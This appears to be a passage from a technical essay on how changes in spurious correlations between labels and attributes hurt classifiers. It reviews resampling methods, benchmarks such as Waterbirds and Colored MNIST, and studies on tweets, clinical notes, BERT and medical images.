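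A labeled sample from the new setting can be used to test the assumption. If it holds, accuracy on that sample should be close to the average of the old cell accuracies, weighted by the new cell shares. At b_test = 0.5, the smoking classifier trained at b = 0.9 should score 72.1%. If it scores only 65% on 400 new users, the difference is about three standard errors, so something other than the correlation has probably changed.

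### Other ways to create the shift

Resampling is not the only way to study such a shift. The alternatives differ mainly in what the experimenter has to alter:

| Method | What the experimenter alters | Control gained |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Which examples enter each set | A chosen b, with real labels and inputs |
| Reweighting the test set | How much each test example counts | The same accuracy, estimated from all the test data |
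| Flipping labels | The label | A chosen b without discarding examples |
| Coloring digits | The image, and sometimes the label | An exact b and an error-free z |
| Pasting objects on backgrounds | The image | Free choice of object and background |
| Inserting an artificial cue | The text or image | The same example with and without the cue |

#### Reweighting

Once a classifier is trained, its accuracy at any b_test follows from its four cell accuracies. One way to compute it is to weight each test example by its cell's target share divided by the cell's actual share. This reweighting is more precise than resampling if the resampled sets have to be small. For example, with a test pool of 2,000 users split equally among the cells, the smoking classifier's estimated accuracy at b_test = 0.1 has a standard error of 1.4 points when the whole pool is reweighted, compared with 2.1 points for a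 resampled set of 500.

Published Waterbirds results already use such weights. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-cell accuracy of 60.0% for standard training. The smallest cell makes up 11% of the test images, so a classifier with 60.0% accuracy in any cell cannot exceed 95.6% on the unweighted test set. The 97.3% is possible because it is an in-distribution average, which weights each cell by its share of the training data. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) also computes the accuracy in each cell before averaging, because the rare cells are so small.

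Weighting cannot supply examples for an empty cell. It also cannot reliably replace resampling in the training set, because a large network can fit every example whatever its weight. The Waterbirds network with 60.0% accuracy in its worst test cell had 100% accuracy in every training cell. A network could still learn from conflicting examples with low weights, so an experimenter who wants few of them in training has to remove the rest.

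#### Flipping labels and coloring digits

Flipping labels can produce any value of b without losing data, but it makes some labels wrong. Suppose half of 500 women smoke and the experimenter wants b = 0.9. The experimenter must relabel 200 of the 250 non-smokers as smokers, so 44% of the women labeled as smokers do not smoke. The relabeled women's tweets still look like those of non-smokers, so p(x|y,z) changes along with p(y|z), and either change could cause a fall in accuracy.

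Colored MNIST, a dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), also has flipped labels but avoids this problem. Handwritten digits from 0 to 4 are labeled 0 and digits from 5 to 9 are labeled 1, then a random 25% of the labels are flipped. Each digit is red or green, and its color matches the resulting label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. Because the flips occur at the same rate in every set and do not depend on color, they do not contribute to the shift. They limit a classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy, below the 85% that color alone achieves on average in training.

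Standard training on the colored digits reached 87.4% accuracy on the training set and 17.1% on the test set. A network that saw the same digits in gray scored 73.5% and 73.0%. The comparison shows directly that color caused the drop and that the digits had not become harder. No equivalent check exists for tweets, because nobody can remove gender from a text and leave the rest intact.

The recipe keeps both marginals fixed only if the two labels are equally common. If 20% of the digits had label 1, reducing the agreement from 90% to 10% would raise the share with color 1 from 26% to 74%. If the labels are unbalanced, an experimenter would have to choose the color rates separately for each label.

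*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of Colored MNIST that is closer to resampling. Each digit gets a random color. For one training set, the experimenters keep a digit with probability 0.9 if its color matches its label and 0.1 otherwise. They swap these probabilities for the test set. The correlation comes entirely from selection, which discards half of the digits on average.

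#### Pasting and inserting

The designers of Waterbirds cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, while in the test set each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds. In unedited photographs, a duck on land may also differ from a duck on water in posture or distance from the camera. Pasting breaks these links between the background and the bird's appearance, so the only correlation between bird and background is the one the designers chose.

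Waterbirds does not keep p(z) fixed, however. The counts in *SwordBench* give these shares:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, p(y=1) | 23% | 22% |
| Water backgrounds, p(z=1) | 26% | 50% |
| Correlation, r | 0.87 | 0 |

The drop in overall accuracy between the two mixes therefore reflects more water backgrounds as well as a weaker correlation. Worst-cell accuracy, the usual metric for this dataset, does not depend on either.

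Edited images also allow experiments that resampling does not, because resampling varies only the strength of the correlation. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that the harm depends on that strength, on how easily a model can learn the attribute, and on how easily it can learn the label. To measure the harm, they took the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels in the worst test cell, divided its value under training with equal weight on all cells by its value under standard training, and took the log. The result rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, as long as there was a correlation. Replacing land and water with rural and urban scenes left it at 1.32.

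An experimenter could get still more control with an artificial cue, by appending a meaningless word to some tweets and comparing the predictions for the same tweet with and without it. The difference directly measures reliance on the cue, without using cells. But such a word is much easier to detect than an author's gender, so the experiment shows that a classifier can rely on a cue but not how much it would rely on a natural one.

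Results can also differ between datasets without artificial cues. Bell and colleagues found that the best of 22 training methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. So a conclusion from one combination of label and attribute needs testing on others.

### SpurBreast: real cases, unmatched marginals

SpurBreast is a recent dataset built mostly by selection. Won and colleagues started with MRI scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients from one hospital. The classifier has to tell slices with a tumor from slices without one. For each attribute, they chose the training and validation slices so that all tumor slices had one value and all tumor-free slices had another. For magnetic field strength, the tumor slices came from 1.5-tesla scanners and the others from 3-tesla scanners. The test set consisted of slices from 150 patients drawn at random beforehand.

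This is the extreme case, b = 1. Both conflicting cells are empty in training, so nothing in the data distinguishes a tumor detector from a scanner detector. Two networks trained on the field-strength set scored 99% in validation but 52% and 55% on the test set. Networks trained on randomly chosen patients scored at least 77%, even with fewer training images, so sample size does not explain the drop. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. When the attribute was ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, test accuracy stayed between 69% and 77%.

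Won and colleagues do not say whether the marginals match, but p(y) is probably about one half throughout their experiments. Apart from rounding, accuracy is always halfway between two figures that they label positive and negative predictive value. Sensitivity and specificity (the shares of tumor slices and of tumor-free slices that a network classifies correctly) would behave this way if the two labels were equally common. If the figures were really predictive values, tumor slices would make up about 61% of the test set in one experiment and 2% in another, although the test patients were the same. The columns are therefore probably mislabeled.

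On that reading, p(z) is not fixed. About half of the training slices come from 1.5-tesla scanners. Won and colleagues report that the network labels all 1.5-tesla images as tumors and all others as tumor-free. It labels 62% of the tumor slices and 59% of the tumor-free slices in the test set as tumors, so about 60% of the test slices must come from 1.5-tesla scanners. The difference matters little here because, if the labels are balanced and the correlation is near zero, a classifier that relies only on the scanner scores about 50% for any mix of scanners.

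The mismatch matters more in a second SpurBreast experiment, which uses image orientation as an artificial cue. In training, tumor slices face up and tumor-free slices face down. One network classified 4% of the tumor slices and 100% of the tumor-free slices in the test set correctly, so it labeled almost every slice tumor-free. This suggests that nearly all the test images face down. If so, orientation hardly varies in the test set, and the fall in accuracy from 100% to 52% reflects a large change in p(z) as well as the loss of the correlation.

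## What controlled experiments have measured

Since 2016, researchers have applied this kind of resampling to tweets, reviews, clinical notes and X-rays. Every study includes a classifier trained with no correction for z, and its results show how much damage the shift does. The experiments differ in how strong they made the training correlation and how far they reversed it:

| Study | Inputs | Label | Attribute | r in training | r after reversal |
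|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landeiro and Culotta | Tweets | City | Gender | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Landeiro and Culotta | Film reviews | Positive or negative | Horror genre | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Ding and colleagues | Clinical notes | Drug abuse | Hospital | −0.31 | 0.60 |
| Tan and colleagues | Six text datasets | Various | Various | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Colored digits, X-rays | Digit group, disease | Color, sex | 0.9 | −1 |

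For studies that tried many pairs, the table gives the largest reversal. The figures for film reviews rest on the assumption that half the reviews are positive, and those for clinical notes on the assumption that half the notes come from each hospital. The studies use different metrics, so a ten-point fall in one study is not equivalent to a ten-point fall in another.

### Tweets and reviews, 2016 to 2018

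The earliest results are mainly of historical interest, because the classifier was a logistic regression whose only inputs were which words a person had used. Landeiro and Culotta collected about 466,000 tweets sent from New York and Los Angeles over four days in June 2015. They filtered out likely bots, celebrities and marketing accounts, then downloaded up to 3,200 tweets from each remaining user. The resulting dataset had about 22,000 different words and 6,000 users, divided equally among the four combinations of city and gender. The task was to predict each user's city.

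Across the 81 pairs of b values, accuracy fell from about 85% to 60% as the gap between the training and test correlations grew. These two figures allow a rough estimate of the cell accuracies. If the classifier trained at b = 0.9 scored 85% on test data with the same correlation and 60% on data with the correlation fully reversed, it was right for about 88% of users in the aligned cells and 57% in the conflicting ones. The 85% is an average over several training correlations, but a true figure of 90% at b = 0.9 would lower the estimate for the conflicting cells only to 56%.

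So the classifier did little better than chance for men in Los Angeles and women in New York. It had still learned something about cities, since a classifier that used only gender would have scored 10% on the reversed test set.

The model's weights suggest how this happened. Landeiro and Culotta compared the weights of the ten words most predictive of the city, such as "brooklyn", "dodgers" and "freeway", with those of the ten most predictive of gender, such as "makeup", "leggings" and "bestie". At b = 0.9, the gender words had fairly low weights, but the model has thousands of words, and many small weights can add up to a strong signal about gender. Looking only at the largest weights could therefore miss the problem.

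Some words had weights with the wrong sign. For example, men might use a word more than women do, while within each gender the word is slightly more common in Los Angeles. If 90% of the men in the training data live in New York, the word will look like evidence for New York. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the whole population reverses within every subgroup. Landeiro and Culotta counted the words whose weight changed sign when they fitted the model to men and women separately instead of to everyone together. For ordinary logistic regression, the share of such words grew quickly as b approached 0.1 or 0.9.

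#### Why horror films did less damage

Logistic regression lost roughly six points of accuracy at most on film reviews, compared with 25 on Twitter. This bound comes from the accuracy axis in Landeiro and Culotta's plot, which runs from 75% to 81%.

One reason is that the shift affects few reviews. With 18% horror films and balanced labels, moving b_test from 0.9 to 0.1 replaces 14.4% of the test set with horror reviews of the opposite label, and another 14.4% with reviews of other films. On Twitter, the same change replaces 80% of the users.

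The other reason is that genre gives little information about the label for most films. At b = 0.9, 90% of horror reviews are positive, which gives an attribute term of 2.20, the same as for men on Twitter. But 41% of the other reviews are also positive, so their attribute term is only −0.36, compared with −2.20 for women on Twitter. Knowing that a film is not horror therefore hardly changes the prediction, which is also why r reaches only 0.37.

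The Gaussian smoking example gives an idea of the combined effect. With balanced marginals, the optimal rule for b_train = 0.9 lost 41.7 points when the correlation reversed. If z = 1 for only 18% of the examples, it loses 8.7 points, about a fifth as much. Applying the same ratio to the 25 points lost on Twitter gives five points, close to what the film plot allows. The match may be partly luck, because judging a review and locating a Twitter user are not equally difficult.

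#### Two attributes of the same reviews

In Landeiro and Culotta's 2018 experiments on Yelp reviews, logistic regression predicted whether a review was positive with an F1 score of 0.95 when there was no shift. Changing the correlation between the label and the reviewer's gender did little harm, because the reviews contained little information about gender for the sentiment classifier to use. A separate classifier trained to predict the reviewer's gender from the text had an F1 score of only 0.64.

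Changing the correlation with the type of business (food or not) was more harmful. In the worst case for logistic regression, a corrected model's F1 score was about 20% higher. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, logistic regression must have dropped to about 0.83 or lower. The greater harm fits the omitted-variable formula, since restaurant reviews are presumably easy to recognize.

### Clinical notes from two hospitals

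Ding and colleagues trained logistic regression to detect documented drug abuse in the social history sections of clinical notes. In training, α was 0.4, so positive labels were less common in the MIMIC notes than in those from the University of Washington. They ran each of the 1,287 feasible settings five times.

When the model used single words as features, its AUPRC ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. It was highest at low values of α and dropped as α rose above 0.4. It did not drop comparably as α fell, as expected, because lowering α strengthens the training correlation. The range covers test sets in which 30%, 50% or 60% of the notes came from MIMIC. These sets had different shares of positive notes (41%, 35% and 32%), which affects AUPRC, so the shift may not account for all of the 0.08 difference.

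This loss is small for at least two reasons. The training correlation was only about −0.31 with equal numbers of notes from each hospital, far weaker than the 0.8 in the Twitter experiment. The task was also easy (AUPRC 0.95), probably because many notes mention drug use explicitly. When the core features predict the label that well, the attribute term changes few predictions.

Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with Sentence-BERT, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers (384 in this version) representing its meaning. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers instead of the words. The best results were about as good as with single words, but performance fell more steeply as α rose. AUPRC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across corrected and uncorrected models. The richer representation of the text therefore didn't make the classifier more robust, possibly because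 the numbers reflect a note's style as well as its content, which makes the hospital easy to infer. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they used one of the smaller Sentence-BERT models.

### BERT on six text datasets

In the experiments above, logistic regression made the final prediction. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole of BERT, so the network could adjust its internal representation to the task. They trained it at a b of about 0.2 and reversed the correlation by testing at about 0.8 (log α of −0.6 and 0.6). The results for standard training on the reversed test set were:

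| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Examples | Worst-group accuracy | Pooled AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | Drug abuse | Hospital | 2,162 | 83% | 0.91 |
| MIMIC-Location | Death in hospital | Route of admission | 1,697 | 37% | 0.48 |
| HateSpeech | Hate speech | Generated text or forum posts | 6,996 | 51% | 0.69 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 3,681 | 28% | 0.39 |
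| MultiNLI | Second sentence does not follow | Fiction or other genre | 62,120 | 36% | 0.49 |
| Civilcomments | Toxic comment | Mention of Black people | 8,207 | 51% | 0.66 |

The groups again appear to be values of z, not cells. If so, a classifier that used only the attribute would score 80% in both groups before the reversal and 20% after it, while random guessing would score 50% both times. Three of the six results are well below 50%, and the 28% for MIMIC-SubpopBench is close to the 20% expected from using the patient's sex alone. If the classifier was right about every aligned case in its worse group, it was right about only 10% of the conflicting ones.

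The AUPRC results are similar. A random ranking would score about 0.5 on these test sets because half the examples are positive. Standard training scored slightly below this on MIMIC-Location and MultiNLI and clearly below it on MIMIC-SubpopBench.

#### Why the datasets differ so much

The log-odds formula suggests that a classifier should degrade most when the core features are weak and the attribute is easy to detect. SHAC has strong core features, and BERT performed well there despite the reversal. Predicting in-hospital death from notes written in the first 48 hours is much harder, and those notes are likely to reveal the patient's sex through pronouns alone.

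The 37% result on MIMIC-Location probably reflects a hard task and a small training set of about 1,000 notes, as well as the changed correlation. Within each admission route, where recognizing the route doesn't help, AUPRC averaged 0.57, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking. The classifier had therefore learned little about mortality.

A lack of data cannot be the whole explanation, however. MultiNLI had by far the most examples, about 37,000 for training, yet it scored second lowest. The classifier's design may have contributed. It encoded the two sentences separately and then combined the results, which makes their details harder to compare than if BERT had read them together. That would weaken the core features but still let the classifier detect the genre.

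These comparisons are only suggestive, because the six datasets differ in many ways. Landeiro and Culotta measured how well gender could be predicted on Yelp, but Tan and colleagues did not measure how well BERT could predict each attribute. Testing the formula would require that measurement and the accuracy of a classifier trained without the correlation.

#### How much depends on the training procedure

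Worst-group accuracy varies moderately between runs. Tan and colleagues trained five times on each dataset, with a new random selection of examples each time, and the standard deviation was between 2 and 6 points. The differences between SHAC and the other datasets are much larger.

Standard training in these experiments also drew equal numbers of examples from each source in every batch. Without this rule, worst-group accuracy under reversal was 7 points higher on Civilcomments, 9 points lower on HateSpeech, and within 3 points on three other datasets. The runs without the rule used default settings, while the main results used tuned ones, so the differences may not be due to the rule. Standard training still failed on MultiNLI and MIMIC-SubpopBench without it.

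The tuning may have made matters worse. For each dataset, Tan and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data that had the same correlation as the training set. If the groups are sources, this criterion favors a model that uses the source, as in the smoking example.

### Training curves and the choice of checkpoint

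If a network relies on the source less at some stages of training than at others, stopping at the right moment could solve the problem. Tan and colleagues examined this by measuring worst-group accuracy throughout training, on test data with the training correlation and on the reversed test set.

In all six datasets, accuracy on data with the training correlation was high from the start of the curves. On data with the correlation reversed, accuracy rose slowly or declined, and the gap never closed. This pattern fits the theory that networks learn easy proxy features first and core features more slowly, although the curves alone don't show which features a network is using.

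Tan and colleagues saved ten checkpoints, or copies of the network, in each full run, so the first measurement came fairly late for the smaller datasets. On SHAC, with 500 steps and 32 notes from each hospital per step, the network would have processed 3,200 notes before the first checkpoint, or about two and a half passes through the training set. The curves may therefore miss the phase in which the network first learned to recognize the hospital.

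They then considered oracle selection, which chooses the checkpoint that does best on the reversed test set itself. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires labeled data from after the shift. Even with oracle selection, no checkpoint's accuracy on the reversed test set came close to the accuracy on data with the training correlation.

Accuracy before the shift is a demanding standard because some of it comes from using the source, so a classifier that ignored the source would fall short of it too. A classifier trained on equal cells is a fairer comparison, and ordinary training still did worse than that, by 4 points on SHAC and 27 on MultiNLI. However, these figures are for the checkpoints that Tan and colleagues selected on validation data, and the best possible checkpoint might have narrowed the gap.

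Training also stopped early if validation accuracy did not improve for three checkpoints in a row. Because the validation data had the same correlation as the training data, this rule could end a run while the network was still slowly learning the core features. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, networks with unlimited data learned the core feature only long after the proxy. The curves therefore show only that no good stopping point existed within these runs, not that longer training would never help.

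The criterion used to select a model can greatly affect its accuracy on the worst cell. Sun and colleagues trained uncorrected networks on CelebA, a set of photographs in which blond hair is correlated with gender. Accuracy on the worst test cell was 40.3% when they selected a model by its average accuracy on validation data, and 80.8% when they selected by worst-cell accuracy instead. The same change raised worst-cell accuracy from 52.2% to 68.3% on a version of CivilComments and from 80.6% to 85.8% on Waterbirds.

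So oracle selection fails in some settings but not all. Hair color is usually visible in a photograph, so standard training may produce a network that is tolerably accurate in every cell. When the core features are as weak as those for predicting death in the hospital, there may be no such network to select. The CelebA result also depends on having validation labels for z, which are needed to compute the worst-cell accuracy.

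### Colored digits and chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues varied the test correlation on images in finer steps. They mixed two distributions, one with only aligned examples and one with only conflicting examples, in 21 proportions. The training set had 5% conflicting examples, so the aligned share b was 0.95 and, if the marginals were balanced, the correlation r was 0.9. The test sets ranged from 0% to 100% conflicting examples.

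On Colored MNIST, the AUC of the uncorrected network fell steadily as the share of conflicting examples grew. The original Colored MNIST flips some labels, but Sun and colleagues describe no such flipping, so a digit's shape should fully determine its label. The network could then have ignored color without losing training accuracy, but it used color anyway, which supports the view that the way networks learn adds to the problem. Gradient-boosted decision trees gave qualitatively similar results, so the preference for color is not unique to neural networks.

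The X-ray task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the attribute. Sun and colleagues used a network already trained on other X-rays to convert each image into 1,376 numbers, then fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets. AUC again fell steadily as the correlation weakened and reversed. A network fine-tuned directly on the images showed the same pattern but had lower AUC overall.

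Sun and colleagues measured how easily a classifier can detect the attribute. Logistic regression on the same 1,376 numbers predicted sex with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.861 for effusion. They point out that breasts are often visible in frontal X-rays and can be easier to see than the disease.

The Gaussian model gives a rough estimate of how strongly the training data favored relying on the patient's sex. In that model, an AUC of 0.861 corresponds to an average core term of about 1.2. With b = 0.95, the attribute term is ±2.9 if the classifier can identify the patient's sex with certainty. The optimal rule for such training data would be wrong about seven in eight conflicting cases. Sun and colleagues present their sweeps as curves without a table of values, so it is hard to say how closely the real classifier matched this estimate.

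### Large language models

BERT dates from 2018 and has about 110 million parameters, far fewer than the language models in wide use today. There seem to be few comparable experiments on large language models. One difficulty is that a model that only follows a written instruction has no training set in which the experimenter has chosen b. The experimenter can set the correlation by fine-tuning the model or by putting labeled examples in the prompt, but the model still has the associations it learned earlier.

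The experiment closest in design to the one on BERT is in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of reviews. Reviews that mentioned ambiance tended to be more positive in the training data and more negative in the test data. The model was less accurate on the test data than one fine-tuned without the correlation, so even a model about 70 times the size of BERT could learn the correlation and lose accuracy when it reversed.

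Two details of the experiment affect how well its result generalizes. The prompts included tags that marked the concept, which made the correlation easier to learn than it would be in ordinary text. The reported accuracy weights each sentiment label equally, so a change in how common each label is would have little effect on it. This removes one of the problems that fixed marginals are meant to solve. But the experiment used a single test set with the correlation reversed, so it cannot show how accuracy changes at correlations between the training one and its reverse.

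*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of a spurious correlation in the training data of language models with 100 million to one billion parameters. The models had to answer questions about six attributes of known individuals and refuse, by replying "I don't know", when asked about unknown ones. The test used 5,000 unknown individuals whose names followed the same distribution as those of the known ones, so that the models could not recognize them by unusual names. Training the models to refuse was less effective when the data contained a spurious correlation. This is evidence that such correlations affect more than classification. The experiment did not measure confounding shift, because it tested refusal rather than the accuracy of label predictions after p(y|z) changes.

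*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on naturally occurring correlations. It compared accuracy on 1,240 examples containing a misleading attribute, ten for each of 124 correlations, with accuracy on 1,240 ordinary benchmark questions. Every model scored 31 to 50 percentage points lower on the misleading examples, and prompting did not correct the problem. The study did not set the correlation or hold the marginals fixed, and the two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap could come from harder questions rather than the misleading attribute.

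## How large the shift is in data nobody has resampled

A simulation can turn a correlation of 0.8 into −0.8 even if nothing similar happens in practice. Landeiro and Culotta give two reasons to expect real correlations to change. One is chance, since training sets are small because labels are expensive. Even if two balanced attributes are unrelated, their correlation will differ by 0.2 or more between the two samples in about one of every six pairs of 100-person samples. The other reason is that the world changes, for example when a disease spreads to a new population or a candidate attracts new kinds of voters. They looked for such changes in two collections of political text.

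### A change of government in Canada

The first task was to predict a Canadian politician's party from parliamentary speeches, with y=1 for Liberals and y=0 for Conservatives. The attribute was whether the speaker's party was in government (z=1). The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament (1997–2000) and the Conservatives during the 39th (2006–2008), so b went from 1 to 0 and r from +1 to −1. This change of 2 in r is larger than any in the simulations.

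Nothing in the initial training data separates talking like a Liberal from talking like a member of the government, as with tumors and scanners in SpurBreast. Landeiro and Culotta measured how quickly a classifier recovers as newer data is added. They started with every speaker from the 36th Parliament, added speakers from the 39th one at a time, and refitted the model after each addition. They held out a fifth of the 39th Parliament's speakers for testing and repeated the procedure for each fifth.

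With five later speakers added, logistic regression was 5 to 15 points less accurate than a version trained on equal cells. It was one of the two slowest methods to recover, but it had caught up by the end of the curve, at about 190 added speakers.

The log-odds formula explains why recovery takes so long. Suppose the training set has N speakers from the old parliament and n from the new one, and that the two parties are equally large. Then b_train is N/(N+n), and the attribute term is log(N/n). With 200 old speakers and 20 new ones, the term is still 2.3, slightly above its value at b = 0.9 in the smoking example. It falls to 0.69 with 100 new speakers and reaches zero only with 200.

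Some of the initial error may have other causes. More than five years separate the two parliaments, so many of the members and issues were different, and the Conservative Party in its present form dates only from 2003. The marginals p(y) and p(z) probably changed too. The governing party is Liberal in one parliament and Conservative in the other, so both marginals can stay fixed only if each party has exactly half the speakers.

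### Health care in tweets from Congress

A complete reversal is possible here because one election changes z for everybody. The second dataset is a better guide to gradual change. It contains 977,000 tweets by 520 members of the US Congress from January 2013 to August 2016. The label is the member's party, and z is whether a tweet contains a health care keyword. Landeiro and Culotta trained on four-week periods from the last twelve weeks of 2013 and tested on four-week periods from 2014 onwards, with equal numbers of tweets from each party.

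The gap δ ranged from about −0.1 to 0.4. Logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.785 with no gap and 0.64 with a gap of 0.4.

Whether 0.4 is a large gap depends on how common the topic is. If half of all tweets were about health care, b would have to change by 0.2 to produce that gap. If only 10% were, b would have to change by 0.6, for example if one party's share of health care tweets fell from 80% to 20%.

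The changed correlation probably does not explain the whole 14.5-point drop. In the Gaussian example with balanced marginals, even the rule for b_train = 0.9 loses only about 10 points of accuracy when δ is 0.4. The comparison is loose because the Congress scores are F1 scores for members, not single tweets. But a model corrected for the topic also lost six or seven points over the same range, which suggests there are other causes as well.

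Several things could explain the loss. New events bring new vocabulary, and the 2016 election campaign falls within the test period. The share of tweets about health care, p(z), could also have changed. The training period came just after the troubled launch of the government's health insurance website in October 2013, so the parties may have been discussing health care in an unusual way. To separate these causes, one could resample each later period so that topic and party have the same correlation as in 2013. Any remaining loss would have to come from something other than a change in that correlation.

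### How collection practices create a correlation

In medical data, the correlation can change without any change in the patients. In SHAC, drug abuse appears in 41.1% of the notes from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from MIMIC. Ding and colleagues think this gap reflects how notes were sampled at the two sites more than how common drug abuse was. SHAC's creators chose about half of the notes by active learning, which here favored notes likely to mention risk factors such as substance use, and drew the rest at random.

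Tan and colleagues describe what happens when a site stops deliberately collecting notes about substance abuse and switches to its routine flow of notes. The share of positive notes drops, so a classifier trained on the old notes overestimates drug abuse there.

For a rough idea of the size, suppose that an invented 22% of routine notes from the University of Washington mention drug abuse and nothing changes at MIMIC. The correlation between MIMIC and drug abuse would weaken from −0.23 to −0.03. However, p(y) would also fall, from 32% to 21%, so this would not be the pure shift that the simulation creates. In another example from Tan and colleagues, the share of notes that discuss the goals of care falls at one source and rises at another, which could leave p(y) unchanged.

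A measurement from SHAC could replace the invented figure. Comparing each hospital's randomly chosen notes with its actively chosen ones would show how far p(y|z) moves when active selection stops. Ding and colleagues combined the two kinds of notes.

Doctors' decisions can have the same effect. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses eICU, a database of intensive care patients, and treats an outcome as known only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test within 12 or 24 hours. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain condition. If its doctors test 200 patients, including 80 of the sick ones, 40% of the labeled patients are positive. If they start testing everyone, the figure drops to 10%. The 20 sick patients they hadn't been testing probably had milder symptoms, so p(x|y,z) changes as well.

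### Hospitals and scanners in X-rays

Differences between sites show how strong a correlation a training set might contain, though not how much it will change later. The values of α and r below are calculated from published counts:

| Data | z=1 and z=0 | Positive at z=1 | Positive at z=0 | α | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC notes | MIMIC, Washington | 19.8% | 41.1% | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Chest X-rays | Mount Sinai, NIH | 34.2% | 1.2% | 28 | 0.49 |
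| Mount Sinai portable X-rays | Wards, emergency department | 41.1% | 32.8% | 1.25 | 0.04 |

All three correlations are weaker than the 0.6 to 0.9 that most of the simulations used in training. The middle row has a far more extreme α than any Tan and colleagues tested, but its r is below 0.5 because only about 10% of the X-rays are positive.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that its networks identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia on the combined data.

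A network trained on data from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled patients. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, close to the 0.802 and 0.750 of networks trained on each hospital separately. Nearly all the apparent advantage of combining the data therefore came from comparing patients from different hospitals, and it would shrink or reverse if the hospitals' pneumonia rates changed.

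Those rates depend partly on labeling. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at NIH. A stricter standard would change p(y|z) even if the patients and scanners stayed the same.

The last row of the table shows that an attribute can be easy to detect but only weakly associated with the label. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told them apart without error. But the odds of pneumonia were only 1.4 times as high on the wards as in the emergency department.

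#### Many weak correlations together

Measuring a single attribute can understate the problem, however, because a label can be correlated with many. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays. The networks identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Of 19 other variables, such as age, a recent fall and the priority of the order, 15 were significantly associated with fracture.

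Badgeley and colleagues then tested the fracture model on sets that paired fracture cases with increasingly similar patients without fractures:

| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random comparison patients | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex distribution | 0.76 |
| All patient variables matched | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables matched | 0.52 |

Balancing only age and sex would have made the model look robust, but it did no better than chance once all the variables were balanced, so it had learned almost nothing about the fractures themselves. An earlier hip-fracture model from another group avoided this failure, keeping an AUC of 0.99 after similar matching, although fewer variables were available to match on.

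More recent work has found substantial reliance of the same kind in cancer images. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, compared two ways of training a classifier on tissue slides from many medical centers. One left out all of a center's slides, and the other left out only some of its cancer types. If the second classifier makes more errors on those types, despite having seen more slides from the center, it has probably learned to associate the center with the types it saw.

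Using a single device doesn't prevent confounding either, according to *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Sensors degrade and software changes, so if a study enrolls its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, a classifier can infer the label from the state of the device.

All of these studies tested models on archived data. Reports of a system losing accuracy in clinical use because p(y|z) changed seem to be much rarer. Such losses may be uncommon, or few hospitals may record the data needed to detect them.

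### Why ordinary benchmarks rarely show the problem

In many benchmarks that test models on data from new places or times, standard training does as well as specialized methods, and models with higher accuracy on familiar data also do better on new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many of these test sets do not contain a harmful change in a spurious correlation, so the results may not mean that such changes are rare. Averaging over a whole test set can also hide a harmful change. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched natural test sets for groups of examples on which higher accuracy on familiar data does not go with higher accuracy on new data, and found them. Because they looked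 specifically for such groups, their results show that the groups exist but not how common they are.

Testing at another hospital does not settle the question, because too much changes at once. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a chest X-ray classification competition, every method scored higher on images from an outside institution than on images from the main one. The two sets differed in how common each disease was, the angle and resolution of the images, and how the organizers had selected them. The difference in disease frequency is enough by itself to affect average precision, the metric used.

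### Choosing a realistic range

The best guide to how far b might move is how far it has moved before. Someone with labeled data from several past periods or sites can calculate b for each and report accuracy over that range as well as at the extremes. Take the smoking classifier trained at b = 0.9:

| b_test | Rule that uses gender | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 84.1% |
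| 0.6 | 77.4% | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 51.3% | 84.1% |

If b has stayed between 0.75 and 0.9 for many years, using gender is reasonable, even though it would fail badly if the correlation reversed. If b has been as low as 0.6, the choice depends on how often that happens and how much harm the errors do.

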